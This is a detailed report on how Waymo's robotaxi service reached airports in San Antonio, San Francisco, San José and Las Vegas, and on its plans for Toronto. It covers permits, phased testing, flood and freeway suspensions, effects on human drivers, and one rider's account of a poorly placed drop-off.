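Waymo did not use a remote stop like the one it had used in Phoenix. Its cars drop passengers at the terminal kerb and pick them up in the rideshare areas that Uber and Lyft also use. This arrangement needed hardly any new airport space and keeps robotaxis from waiting at the terminal door while passengers collect their bags.

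It is less clear who approved the service and on what terms. Neither KSAT's report nor Waymo's October announcement mentions a permit, a fee or a vote. Waymo presumably made the agreement with the city's aviation department, which runs the airport, but the city council may also have had a role in the decision.

Jesus Saenz, the department's director of airports, gave his reasons in Waymo's October announcement. He said the airport was committed to "embracing cutting-edge technology and innovation" and that visitors heading downtown and residents with early flights now had another way to travel. The extra choice helps at five in the morning, when other rides can be scarce. But the announcement was company publicity, and Saenz did not mention how the cars had performed in tests or what the airport would earn from them.

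The local objections that the San Antonio Report covered were to a Tesla robotaxi depot. City staff recommended refusing the zoning change because the depot did not fit the way the area was developing, and Commissioner Melissa Loseff argued that the city had meant the neighbourhood to be dense and walkable. These land-use objections would not apply to a few cars at an airport kerb, but Waymo could face them if it wanted a large depot in a similar neighbourhood.

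### The flood and the reopening

In April, only a few days after the airport service began, an empty Waymo car tried to drive along a flooded street elsewhere in San Antonio and was swept away. Waymo responded by suspending rides throughout the city, including at the airport.

Karlis (2026) reported in *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers after flood waters* that passengers could ride again by 17 September. The cars had spent a few weeks before that driving around the city without customers. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) describes two software changes. Alerts now respond faster to changing weather such as heavy rain, and the cars are better at detecting floodwater and adjusting their routes. The article gives no test results for either change.

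The same article says that Waymo pulled all its cars nationwide in May, after another car was stranded in Atlanta, and gradually returned to Phoenix and other cities over the summer. That does not fit Sky Harbor's figures, which show 34,352 robotaxi trips in May and 31,166 in June, both within 5% of the year before. The article may have mistaken a software recall for a withdrawal of the cars.

On 14 October, less than four weeks after rides resumed, Waymo opened its San Antonio service, including airport trips, to everyone. This ended a long waiting list, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo scraps San Antonio waitlist for self-driving robotaxi rides* (2026). In September, Waymo had only a few dozen cars in the city. With so few cars, the airport risked less kerb crowding than a big tourist market would, but passengers may wait longer for a ride. Waymo claims "hundreds of thousands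 of riders" for San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa combined, but has not reported airport trips separately.

### How long each airport took

For Phoenix, the starting point below is the first employee driving at Sky Harbor. For San Antonio, it is the start of employee rides in the city, which is the best available estimate of when the first airport test took place there.

| Step | Phoenix | Time from start | San Antonio | Time from start |
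|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2022 | – | November 2025 | – |
| First selected riders | November 2022, at the station | 6 months | 31 March 2026, at the terminal | About 5 months |
| Open to everyone at a remote stop | 16 December 2022 | 7 months | No such stage | – |
| First selected riders at the terminals | Mid-December 2023, at night | 19 months | 31 March 2026 | About 5 months |
| Open to everyone at the terminals | 27 August 2024 | 27 months | 14 October 2026 | About 11 months |

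In Phoenix, Waymo took seven months to open its train station stop to everyone, and another 20 months to do the same at the terminals. It was the first company to try this, and the restriction to night hours suggests that crowded kerbs were the main concern. Waymo's own readiness probably mattered at least as much as the airport's permission, because it kept testing for eight months after the airport had let it in at night.

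By the time San Antonio's airport service began, Waymo had 19 months of round-the-clock experience at the Phoenix terminals. It could also use an existing pick-up area. Without the suspension of about five months, San Antonio might have opened fully after about six months, close to the time Phoenix needed for a stop at a train station. With experience, Waymo seems to have brought its cars closer to the terminal door, but not to have made the first few months of testing much shorter.

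## Airport permits in San José and San Francisco

Officials in the San Francisco Bay Area disclosed more than San Antonio, which let robotaxis up to its terminal without publishing the terms. San José Mineta International Airport (SJC) authorised Waymo to serve its terminals on 4 September 2025, and Waymo (2025) announced the decision that day. San Francisco International Airport (SFO) gave its permission 12 days later. Waymo was carrying passengers at SJC by the end of the year. Service took longer to start at SFO, which divided its permission into phases and put Waymo's stop a train ride from the terminals.

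### Thirty days to make a map

Waymo needed SFO's permission even to map the airport's roads. The mapping agreement ran from 14 March to 13 April 2025, and the airport could extend it by 30 days, according to the San Francisco Office of the Mayor's *Mayor Lurie Gives Waymo Green Light to Map Roadways Around San Francisco* (2025).

A human driver had to be in control of the mapping cars at all times. Waymo could use no more than two cars at once, and they could not carry members of the public. The company also had to share the cars' locations through SFO's existing geofence, a virtual boundary that registers vehicles when they cross it. Airports commonly use geofences to count app-based cars and charge them fees. The geofence would also have let SFO check the two-car limit remotely.

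These conditions made the mapping about as risky as two ordinary cars driving around the airport. But people did all the driving, so SFO learned nothing about how the Waymo Driver would perform at a busy kerb. Airport director Mike Nakornkhet called the permit a first step in a "comprehensive evaluation", and the mayor's office said nobody had yet decided whether to allow passengers.

The talks about passengers lasted through the summer. On 4 September, SFO spokesperson Doug Yakel said the airport was meeting Waymo about permit terms but had no set timeline, according to KQED's *Waymo Knows the Way to San José (Airport)*. Waymo received its permit within two weeks. An airport can be close to a decision without a public timeline, so the lack of a date in Orlando is weak evidence of a long wait.

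### From test cars to paying passengers at SFO

The City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Takes Key Step Toward Launching Waymo at SFO* describes the three phases the new permit covered. They resemble the stages in which Waymo opens a city, except that the airport had a say in when the company could start the next phase.

| Phase | Who could ride | Who sat at the wheel | What let the next phase begin |
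|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised tests | No passengers mentioned | A safety driver | No published criteria |
| 2. Driverless tests | Waymo employees and designated airport staff | Nobody | The airport's approval, announced on 29 January 2026 |
| 3. Paid pilot | Selected Waymo customers | Nobody | No further phase in the permit |

The supervised tests let Waymo find mistakes while someone could still brake. In the driverless tests, airport staff could try the service themselves, so SFO did not have to rely entirely on Waymo's account of the rides. An employee who knows the airport's roads may also notice a bad stopping place that a Waymo engineer would miss.

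The city did not publish a pass mark for either set of tests, such as a minimum number of trips or a limit on how often safety drivers took over or cars blocked a lane. The permit has safety and data reporting requirements, but the city's announcement does not list the data. The public record therefore does not show whether Waymo met a fixed standard or airport officials became satisfied with what they saw.

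Major events in the area may also have affected the timing. The first selected customers rode on 29 January, shortly before the Super Bowl at Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara, and Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana mentioned the millions of people travelling to the area for major events that year. There is no evidence that SFO cut the tests short for the game, but the airport and Waymo both had an obvious reason to want the service running by then.

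On 24 September 2025, Waymo (2025) notified the California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that regulates passenger carriers, that SFO had authorised it to provide passenger service under a commercial ground transportation permit. Customer rides began four months later, although Waymo already had the legal right to carry paying passengers. Because a single permit covered all three phases, Waymo and the airport did not have to negotiate a new agreement after each round of tests, and the airport could still delay paid rides until it was ready.

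The notice also shows that several bodies regulate an airport trip in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where a car may drive without a driver, the utilities commission regulates passenger service, and the airport controls its own roads. Florida has no comparable state permits, so the airport authority's decision matters more in Orlando.

Waymo took about five months to go from its first tests to its first airport riders in San Antonio. At SFO, it took almost as long to go from the pilot permit to the first selected customers, and ten and a half months counting from the mapping agreement. The mapping was due to end in mid-April, or mid-May at the latest, so most of the extra time was spent agreeing on the permit.

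Only the driverless tests led directly to paid rides at SFO. WFTV did not report which kind Waymo ran in Orlando.

### Why SFO's stop is a train ride away

When Waymo received its SFO permit, it said it planned to use the airport's Kiss & Fly area, a short AirTrain ride from the terminals (Waymo, 2025). By the time customers could ride, the stop had moved to the Rental Car Center. Neither the airport nor Waymo gave a reason for the change.

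Arriving passengers take the AirTrain's Blue Line, which runs 24 hours a day, then go to Island 3 on the Level 1 kerb, according to SFO's *Autonomous Rides* page. The train takes about ten minutes, according to *SFGATE*'s report on the opening, quoted in *Waymo begins service at SFO, but not at the terminals*. The transfer is a minor inconvenience unless passengers have a lot of luggage.

SFO has not publicly explained why it kept Waymo away from the terminals, but the most likely reason is traffic. Uber and Lyft made around 800,000 trips a month to and from the airport in late 2023. The airport was already trying to spread human-driven cars out. It sends passengers taking an Uber or Lyft from the domestic terminals to Level 5 of a garage, and encourages departing passengers to choose a garage or arrivals-level drop-off at peak times. It would have been odd to start a robotaxi pilot at the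 terminal kerb while trying to reduce traffic there.

A car that has trouble navigating at the Rental Car Center does not delay traffic heading to departures, and the same is true at Phoenix's Sky Train stations. The garage that Uber and Lyft use would have been a harder place to start because satellite positioning is unreliable there.

In January 2026, Waymo (2026) said it would gradually admit all its riders over the following months and planned to serve other places at SFO, including the terminals. In late May, after nearly four months of paid rides, SFO's page for riders still listed only the Rental Car Center and described the service as open to select passengers. In Phoenix, expanding to the terminals took about a year.

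### San José's direct route to the terminals

SJC published a shorter plan, with driverless tests for Waymo employees followed by a public opening later in 2025, according to AviationPros' *San José Mineta International Airport Set to Be the First Commercial Airport*. The plan did not include a separate phase with safety drivers, although Waymo may have run one before the announcement or not mentioned it. State regulators had already approved commercial service in San José in May.

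Waymo's stops are at the Ground Transportation Centers of Terminals A and B, so passengers do not need to take a train. Mookie Patel, the city's director of aviation, credited the "ease and simplicity" of the airport's layout. Though he was promoting his airport, the explanation is plausible because SJC has two terminals and far less traffic than SFO. A company can learn two pick-up areas faster than SFO's ring of terminals with stacked roads and a garage.

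Sources differ slightly on when service at San José's airport (SJC) opened. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reported it together with the start of freeway rides in November 2025, but ABC7 News' *Waymo now approved to take passengers to and from SFO* (2026) dated the first passenger drop-offs to December. KQED may have been referring to the announcement and ABC7 to the first trips. Either way, SJC went from authorisation to passengers in about two to three months, faster than SFO, even though SJC's stops are at the terminals.

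SFO's slower opening is hard to blame on the technology alone, because Waymo was using the same system at San José, in the same region and the same months. The airports differed in their layout, their traffic and how much testing they required, and Orlando's authority will judge these factors for itself. MCO is more like SFO than San José in its stacked roads and number of passengers, but its authority could still choose a terminal stop from the first day.

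### What freeways added

Freeway rides made Waymo's service to both airports more useful because many Bay Area trips run the length of the peninsula between San Francisco and San José. Some of these trips had taken 45 minutes or more on ordinary streets, and freeways cut the time dramatically, according to *Waymo halts freeway rides after robotaxis struggle in construction zones* (2026). Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, first to selected riders and only where the freeway was "meaningfully faster". By January its Bay Area service covered 260 square miles and reached both airports.

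Freeways made more destinations practical from SJC. A traveller could go from the terminal to San Francisco without spending hours on streets with traffic lights. At SFO, freeways helped make up for the time lost on the AirTrain. A passenger who has to spend ten minutes getting to the car will be less patient with a slow drive afterwards.

The benefit has been unreliable. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, just before a holiday weekend, after its cars drove into construction zones (SFist, 2026). The rides resumed in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*), after a software update meant to improve how the cars handled construction and emergency closures (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

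On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, just south of SFO, on US Route 101, the main freeway serving the airport. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass two Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers weave across the lanes to slow the vehicles behind them.

The DMV then banned Waymo from freeways on 11 November. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and "recurring incursions" into work zones, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo said in response that the Route 101 episode had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the events "largely isolated incidents".

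Nobody outside Waymo can say how rare these mistakes were without knowing how many freeway miles its cars drove. But the DMV has the stronger argument on the narrower point, because Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways once to fix how they handled construction zones, and three of them made the same kind of mistake about three months after they returned.

Waymo's wider pause also covers Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but the company is still testing on freeways with safety drivers, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The California order has no end date. Waymo must first show the DMV that its corrections work, and Potter reports that the company must also prove its cars can reliably detect emergency vehicles and construction zones as part of this.

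Reports differ on what the order means for SFO. In *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, Barmann (2026) wrote that Waymo would not be available for airport trips. But Waymo told the Associated Press that it was still operating normally on surface streets (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026), and the DMV's order concerns freeways rather than airports. A car can reach the Rental Car Center without using a freeway. Barmann may be right that Waymo has stopped offering the trip, but he does not quote Waymo or SFO about it. During the May pause, SFist had said only that riders could not get to SFO by freeway.

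In the ten months since Waymo began serving customers at SFO, two pauses have made freeway rides unavailable for about three months in total. The airport did not change Waymo's permission during either pause. A company can meet all of an airport's requirements and still lose the freeway access that makes the service worth using.

### What human drivers could lose

Uber, Lyft and taxi drivers have reason to worry about robotaxis at airports, which provide a steady supply of passengers, many of them going a long way. If a robotaxi takes one of these passengers, a human driver loses the fare or waits longer for the next one, usually without pay, and the driver's fuel, insurance and car payments don't fall as much as their income.

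The Teamsters, a large American union with many professional drivers, took part in the public discussion at SFO from the start. In the mayor's announcement of the mapping permit, Peter Finn, the union's vice president for the western region, thanked Mayor Daniel Lurie for "bringing the parties together" and praised Nakornkhet for creating a template that considered "the impact on safety, jobs, and the community".

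Finn's response was more welcoming than one might expect from a union whose members could lose work. But he was commenting on a 30-day permit for two cars with people at the wheel, so he was not endorsing driverless pick-ups. He also did not say in his statement what the union wanted for drivers, such as a cap on robotaxi trips or money for those who lost income. Many of the people most at risk of losing work at SFO drive for Uber and Lyft as independent contractors, and the Teamsters do not necessarily speak for them.

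The city's announcement of the pilot permit in September included no union statement and nothing about drivers' jobs. Lurie argued that the service would expand transport options, boost tourism and support the city's "economic comeback". Nakornkhet emphasised safety and convenience. Mawakana later called SFO one of the features riders had requested most, and said Waymo was improving road safety in San Francisco. SJC's officials made similar arguments but put more emphasis on innovation.

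These arguments are about passengers and the local economy, and they can all be true even if drivers earn less. The claim about tourism is the most relevant to drivers' earnings, because more visitors would mean more rides for everyone. But drivers would benefit only if robotaxis attracted enough new visitors to make up for the fares drivers lost to them, and none of the officials offered an estimate.

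The effect on a driver's income depends on what share of that income comes from airport trips, how many of those trips robotaxis take, and how pay changes on the rest. The city and the two airports gave none of these figures when they announced their permits.

Phoenix Sky Harbor's monthly record of 46,446 robotaxi trips equals about 6% of the trips Uber and Lyft made at SFO each month in late 2023. If SFO had that many robotaxi trips, each one replaced an Uber or Lyft trip, and the loss fell evenly on all drivers, a driver who earned half their income at the airport would lose about 3% of their total income. The loss would be larger if competition also lowered pay per trip, and smaller if some Waymo passengers would otherwise have taken a train or driven themselves.

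Losses for particular groups could be much bigger than the average. Taxi trips at Sky Harbor fell by 2% in 2023, 7% in 2024 and 19% in 2025, the first full year in which anyone could take a Waymo from the terminals at any hour. Growth in trips by Uber and similar companies slowed from 16% in 2023 to 9% in 2024 and 6% in 2025.

One would expect this pattern if robotaxis were taking passengers from both, and it is the best evidence here for the drivers' side, but it is far from proof. Taxis were already losing customers before Waymo reached the terminals, Uber's growth might have slowed anyway as travel settled down after the pandemic, and the counts do not separate these causes.

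Trip counts also do not measure drivers' earnings. If Uber's trips at an airport rise by 6% while the number of drivers rises by 10%, each driver gets fewer trips on average. If enough drivers quit, those who remain could get more trips each even as the total falls. A proper test would measure drivers' hourly earnings after expenses, counting waiting time, before and after robotaxis arrived, and compare the change with that at similar airports without robotaxis.

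For now, the location of Waymo's stop at SFO gives drivers there some protection. Uber and Lyft can drop passengers at the terminal door, while Waymo passengers have to take the train, and their ride is slower without freeways. At SJC, Waymo stops at the terminals, so drivers' only advantage is a faster ride, and that may end when the DMV's order does.

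## One reporter's rides in Las Vegas and the airport service there

Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas opened to Waymo's passengers on 21 October 2026, almost nine months after San Francisco's airport did, with stops at the terminals from the first day. About two weeks later, the Quebec car journalist Alain Kuhn Von Kuhnenfeld took several Waymo rides, by day and by night, while in the city for SEMA, a trade show for car parts and accessories. He does not mention a trip to the airport, but the ride he remembered best went wrong at the drop-off, the part of a trip that most concerns an airport.

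### Booking and boarding

Riders pay in the app through Apple Pay or Google Pay. When the car arrived, the reporter could unlock the sliding doors in the app or set them to open as he approached. A screen inside showed his name, so he knew he was in the right car. On his first trip, a short video explained how everything worked. Once everyone was buckled in and the doors were shut, he only had to press a start button.

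Passengers can set the temperature before the car arrives and play music from their own Spotify or YouTube Music Premium account. They must keep their seat belts on and may not touch the steering wheel or pedals. Waymo can bar people who break its rules, sometimes permanently.

He rode in an Ojai, the first vehicle Waymo designed as a robotaxi. Waymo's earlier cars were consumer models with added equipment (Quartz, 2026). Most of the differences are in the cabin. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) describes a low step, a flat floor and three large screens. The cabin also has braille markings, controls that work with a screen reader, and a handle built into the seat for people who need support getting in or out. The low step and flat floor should also help passengers with suitcases.

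Members of the public first rode in an Ojai in late May 2026, for free, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. By late summer all riders in those three cities could get one, and the commercial fleet had about 300, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). In October, Waymo announced a silver version with new seats, rear armrests and a wireless phone charger. It was starting to produce this version at its plant in Mesa, Arizona, and Las Vegas was among the first three cities due to get it.

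The Ojai still has a steering wheel and pedals. Even after several trips, Kuhn Von Kuhnenfeld found it funny to watch the wheel turn in front of an empty seat.

### Green lights and an exit ramp

When a light turned green and the way was clear, the car accelerated without hesitating, which the reporter listed among its strengths. He did not time the starts or compare them with those of other cars.

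He was less comfortable on an exit ramp. He would have held the steering wheel at one angle through the curve, but he felt two or three corrections, as if somebody were steering with a game controller. He did not write that the car left its lane or came close to anything, so the problem he described was discomfort. The software could cause that feeling by making small changes each time it recalculates the car's path, but so could a ramp that tightens halfway round.

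He does not name the ramp. If it led off a freeway, passengers will not meet it until Waymo's freeway pause ends.

### Two minutes in a car park

The article's headline comes from an episode at the end of one trip. It began well, with the Ojai finding the entrance to the car park at the reporter's destination and driving in. He was pleased that it had not left him at the side of the street.

The Waymo then stopped behind a car that was starting to reverse, and blocked its way. The screen showed a prompt to get out, and the reporter did so right away. After the door closed, he estimated, at least two minutes passed before the Waymo drove off.

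His two minutes start when the door closed and leave out the time he took to get out. If the driver of the other car stayed put, that driver was therefore stuck for somewhat longer. Kuhn Von Kuhnenfeld reports no contact between the cars.

Two things went wrong. The first was where the Ojai stopped. If the other car's reversing lights were already on when the Ojai pulled up, its cameras probably registered them and the software made a poor choice. If the other driver started to reverse a moment later, a human taxi driver might easily have stopped in the same spot.

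The two-minute delay afterwards is harder to excuse, because a human driver who noticed the problem would have rolled forward a few metres within seconds. The reason for the delay is unknown. The Ojai may have been waiting for the reversing car to finish its manoeuvre while that car's driver waited for the Ojai to leave, a standoff that two human drivers usually end with a gesture. The software may also have requested help from Waymo's remote assistance staff and spent some of the time waiting for a reply, though the article does not mention any contact with them.

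### Why a place to stop is hard to choose

In traffic, lane markings, signals and the vehicle ahead leave a car only a few options at any moment, and other road users broadly expect it to keep moving. At the end of a trip, there may be dozens of places where it could physically stop, and usually no marking shows which is best. The software has to find a legal spot within a short walk, check whether the doors can open safely, and account for whom the car will block. These requirements conflict because the spot closest to an entrance, though convenient for the passenger, is often where a stopped car is most in the way.

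The choice is harder because a stopped car stays in one place for longer. A moving car occupies a stretch of road for a second or two, so its software mainly needs to predict what other people will do in the next few seconds. A car that stops for a passenger may stay for a minute or more, and the exact time is unpredictable because it depends on the passenger. The software would have to predict whether anyone nearby will want to leave during that time. An occupied parked car looks much like an empty one until its lights come on, and in a car park the stopped car could block nearly any of the parked ones.

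Then the car has to pull out again, perhaps with another vehicle now in its path. A system can be very good at keeping its distance at 40 miles an hour and still be clumsy at pulling out.

Robotaxi companies in Las Vegas have often avoided the problem by fixing the stops in advance. When Amazon's Zoox opened its service in September 2025, passengers could travel only between five places, including the Luxor hotel and a Topgolf venue, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. Motional, which Hyundai controls, put its cars on Uber's app in March 2026. Motional (2026) listed designated locations for the cars, including zones that two resorts already used for app-based cars. Even Waymo, which offers many more destinations, has a reserved area with its own signs at Allegiant Stadium, the Las Vegas Raiders' home. Waymo (2026) announced the area in August as part of a sponsorship deal.

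A fixed stop lets a company check in advance that a car can pull in, open its doors and leave without trapping anybody. No one had done that for the row of parked cars where the Ojai stopped. But these companies' choice of fixed stops doesn't prove that their software can't find a place to stop by itself. A resort that sends all app-based cars to one zone does so for human drivers too, and a signposted area at a stadium is good advertising.

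A terminal kerb needs this kind of preparation more than most places. The many ground transportation companies at Harry Reid International Airport have to share what its operating rules call "limited capacity", and those rules cover the kerbs as well as the roads and car parks.

Slow departures could reduce the number of cars a pick-up bay there can serve. Suppose a car normally occupies a bay for two minutes, so the bay can serve 30 cars an hour. If every car took two extra minutes to leave, the bay could serve only 15. If one car in 50 did so, the average stay would rise to 2.04 minutes, and the bay would lose about 2% of its capacity. The airport could tolerate that loss, though passengers behind the slow car would still be annoyed.

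An airport manager would want to know how often such delays happen. A marked bay helps by marking roughly where the car should stop, but the car still has to find a free space within the zone, deal with a badly parked vehicle and pull out past people with luggage.

### How far one rider's account goes

Kuhn Von Kuhnenfeld's account is good evidence that an Ojai can stop in a bad place and be slow to leave it. He was in the car, he had no obvious reason to invent the episode, and he also praised the booking, the cabin and the way the car pulled away. Waymo does not mention any similar episode in its own descriptions of the Ojai.

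We can't tell from his account how often this happens. He took "several" trips and gave no exact number. If he took six and one ended in a bad drop-off, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 0.4% to 64%, assuming the trips were independent. The fault could therefore be very rare or affect most rides.

His rides were also not a random sample. He chose the destinations and times, a trade show was on, and writers give more space to a blocked car than to an uneventful arrival. He also had no human driver's performance on the same trips for comparison. Many Uber drivers have stopped behind someone who wanted to back out, though few would have stayed for two minutes after the passenger left.

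His crash-free trips are even weaker evidence of safety, and the company's record over millions of miles is a far better source.

The article also repeats Waymo's target of starting in Toronto in 2028, with a link to the company's website. The reporter did not look into the date himself. His own comment on Toronto was that he would like to see the car try the same manoeuvre there after a snowfall, because in Las Vegas the road was dry and the lines in the car park were easy to see.

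### The service he was riding in

Waymo (2025) announced on 3 November 2025 that it would start carrying passengers in Las Vegas the following summer. It had driven there on and off for years, and said the traffic was similar to traffic in cities it already served. The airport was already a longer-term aim, according to Future Transport-News.

Nevada, unlike Florida, requires a state permit for this business. In June 2026 Waymo applied to the Nevada Transportation Authority, which regulates passenger carriers, to operate in Clark County with up to 1,000 vehicles in its first 12 months. The county includes Las Vegas and the Strip. The authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) shows that Waymo asked from the start to serve two airports, Harry Reid and the smaller Henderson Executive.

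While the application was pending, Waymo prepared to carry employees in Las Vegas without safety drivers (Waymo, 2026). The authority's commissioners unanimously approved the application on 20 August, along with applications from Tesla and Aviari Services.

The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) summarised the conditions of the approval the next day. Before carrying the public, each company had to provide vehicle inspection documents, carry the required insurance and submit its fares. Each company must also report crashes, give first responders an emergency contact who answers at any hour, and get the authority's consent before changing its approved operating conditions or the boundary of its approved area. The cars had to be in service within 120 days of the permit.

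Waymo needed much less time than that, admitting its first public riders on 14 September, 25 days after the vote and just in time to meet its promise of a summer launch. It began with a few dozen vehicles, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*, a Reuters report, so it was far below the limit of 1,000.

Reports from that day differ in how open they make the service sound. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, wrote that the cars were available to the general public. The Reuters report begins similarly but adds that Waymo would invite riders, and Kuhn Von Kuhnenfeld confirms that it was still doing so in November. Both residents and visitors can sign up in the app and wait for an invitation. The wait could easily be longer than a three-night stay, so a tourist would do well to sign up before travelling.

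Herger adds that Waymo's Las Vegas fleet was its first to consist mainly of Ojais, which explains why a visitor would ride in one. *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* (Chen, 2026) describes the initial service as being for people around the Strip, the boulevard of casino hotels.

The service area covered 24 square miles in October, less than half of Orlando's original 60. Herger describes it as running along the Strip as far north as Sahara Avenue, and from the edge of Spring Valley in the west to Winchester in the east. McCarthy wrote on 22 October, in *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport*, that the area includes downtown. This is probably a mistake or a loose use of "downtown", since downtown Las Vegas lies north of Sahara Avenue and Waymo did not mention an extension. A traveller staying on Fremont Street, in the old centre, may therefore be outside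 the area, so the app's map is worth checking before relying on a ride.

### Zoox and Waymo at Harry Reid International Airport

The area the state approved included the airport, but each company also needed authorisation from the Clark County Department of Aviation, which runs the airport, to pick up passengers there.

The county sets terms for robotaxis at the airport terminals, as airports in Florida can, but it has less control elsewhere. In August, while the state was considering Tesla's application, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the county does not authorise robotaxis on its roads but is "directly impacted" by them. Fortune described the county as having to deal with the consequences of permits whose terms it did not set.

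Zoox was the first company to receive approval. Its small four-seat vehicle has two rows of seats that face each other and no steering wheel or pedals. Federal safety standards require those controls, so Zoox could not charge fares until the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration granted it a temporary exemption on 31 July 2026. Paid rides in Las Vegas began on 10 August and airport trips on 3 September, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026). Waymo's Ojai has ordinary controls, so Waymo did not need an exemption on that ground.

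AviationPros' *Zoox Launches First Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service at Las Vegas Airport* reports that Zoox spent several months testing and mapping at the airport, and working with the aviation department on the requirements, before the airport opened to it. James Chrisley, the county's director of aviation, said the service would help the airport learn how the technology could operate alongside its many other kinds of transport. In the announcements about either company, he gave no results from the tests.

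The local television station KTNV reported in *Zoox robotaxis now picking up and dropping off travelers at Harry Reid* that dozens of people rode on the first day. The airport had put up signs to the stops, and Zoox's vehicles use lights and sounds to help passengers find the right one in a crowd. Luggage goes on the cabin floor, which has room for about one piece per passenger when all four seats are taken. Joel Rubin, an arriving traveller, told the station that any new technology "may take a little while" to perfect.

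Waymo followed on 21 October, just over five weeks after its first public rides in the city. Its stops are in zones for autonomous vehicles on what Waymo calls Ground Zero Level, which is presumably the Level 0 mentioned in descriptions of Zoox's stops.

| | Zoox | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| First airport passengers | 3 September 2026 | 21 October 2026 |
| Terminal 1, drop-off | Departures level, by check-in | Level 0 |
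| Terminal 1, pick-up | Level 0, below baggage claim | Level 0 |
| Terminal 3, both | Level 0, outside baggage claim | Level 0 |
| Who could ride at the start | Riders booking in the Zoox app | People already admitted to Waymo's Las Vegas service |
| Destinations | The Convention Center, the Sphere, an arena and many Strip resorts | Anywhere in the 24-square-mile service area |

For people flying out of Terminal 1, the Zoox stop is better because it is next to check-in, while Waymo's passengers get out on Level 0 and have to go up with their bags. For arriving passengers, the two stops are about equally good, and the destination matters more. Waymo can take them to an address that is not on Zoox's list if it has given them access to its service.

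Waymo said it would gradually admit more riders to the airport service before opening it to everyone, but gave no date. Neither company's launch announcement listed the airport's fee.

Waymo's quick progress probably owed something to Zoox. By the time Waymo began public service to the terminals, the airport had already chosen stops, put up signs and handled seven weeks of driverless traffic. Orlando's airport has no robotaxi service on its own roads to learn from. The Las Vegas airport is also right beside the Strip, and cars can get there on ordinary streets, so the freeway pause is less of a nuisance than at San Francisco's airport.

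More companies may want to use the same kerbs. Broderick (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, that Motional's cars on Uber now run driverless in the city. Their original stops included the Town Square shopping district near the airport but no terminal. The state's August decision alone allows Tesla up to 5,000 cars in its first year, on top of 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari. Even if only a small part of those 7,000 cars reach the road, the aviation department will have to decide how many can wait on Level 0 at once.

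## The plan to carry passengers in Toronto in 2028

Waymo does not yet carry anyone in Toronto. On 16 October 2026 it announced that people would begin driving its cars there within days to map the streets. Tests with safety drivers would follow, and the company hoped to carry its first riders in 2028. Ontario had admitted Waymo to a provincial pilot programme for automated vehicles, but the programme covers only testing, and the regulation behind it expires in October 2027.

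Waymo (2026) did not specify the month of the first rides, the boundaries of the service area or the number of cars. Carrying "first riders" is also an easier target to meet than opening the service to everyone. In Orlando and San Antonio, Waymo limited its first public rides to people it had invited, so it could meet the Toronto target in December 2028 by admitting a few hundred people from its sign-up list. The announcement does not mention Toronto Pearson, the city's main airport.

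The approval came fairly quickly. Waymo's representatives and hired lobbyists had been talking to Toronto's transport managers and the mayor's staff since December 2025, according to blogTO's *Doubts loom over Waymo taking over Toronto streets with robo taxis* (2026). In April the company was still planning to apply to the province, so the application took six months at most.

The cars appeared soon after the announcement. In early November, *Waymo cars already appearing on Toronto streets despite worries* (MobileSyrup, 2026) reported that residents had seen them and were already raising safety concerns. *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Can the city learn from past mistakes?* (McGrath, 2026) had put the first test drives in 2027, but *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) confirms that testing began in October.

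Vorano reports that the first cars are Jaguars, which normally carry Waymo's fifth-generation system. Waymo's claims about snow concern its sixth-generation system, so how the Jaguars handle snow in Toronto this winter would be only weak evidence, good or bad, about the newer sensors. Mapping and local driving experience should be useful to both generations.

### What Ontario's pilot programme allows

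Ontario bans most automated vehicles from its public roads. It allows level 4 cars such as Waymo's only for testing, and only if the province has approved the owner to test, under the Government of Ontario's *Pilot Project*, the regulation that governs the province's pilot programme. Every car needed a driver when the programme began in 2016. The province opened it to driverless tests in 2019, according to the Government of Ontario's *Automated Vehicle Pilot Program*, a guide for applicants.

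The owner of a test car must also be the company that built it or converted it into an automated vehicle. So Element Fleet Management, the Toronto company that will look after Waymo's cars, could not buy a fleet of them and apply by itself. Waymo presumably qualifies as the converter of the Jaguars. The Ojai is harder to classify, because Waymo designed it as a robotaxi but based it on another carmaker's platform. If it counts as a car built to be automated, the applicant must be its original manufacturer and must also meet federal registration rules.

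A safety driver must stay in the driver's seat and monitor the car at all times, and is legally the driver even while the software is steering. According to *Waymo eyes Toronto launch in 2028. Here's what to know* (Casaletto, 2026), Waymo's current approval covers manual driving and testing, with trained staff at the wheel during the initial phase.

A company in the programme must file a new application before it can remove the driver. It must declare that earlier testing showed the technology to be safe, and the ministry may ask for proof. It must also accept full liability, describe the conditions the car is designed for and explain how the car would come to a safe stop. The car must carry signs identifying it as a driverless test vehicle.

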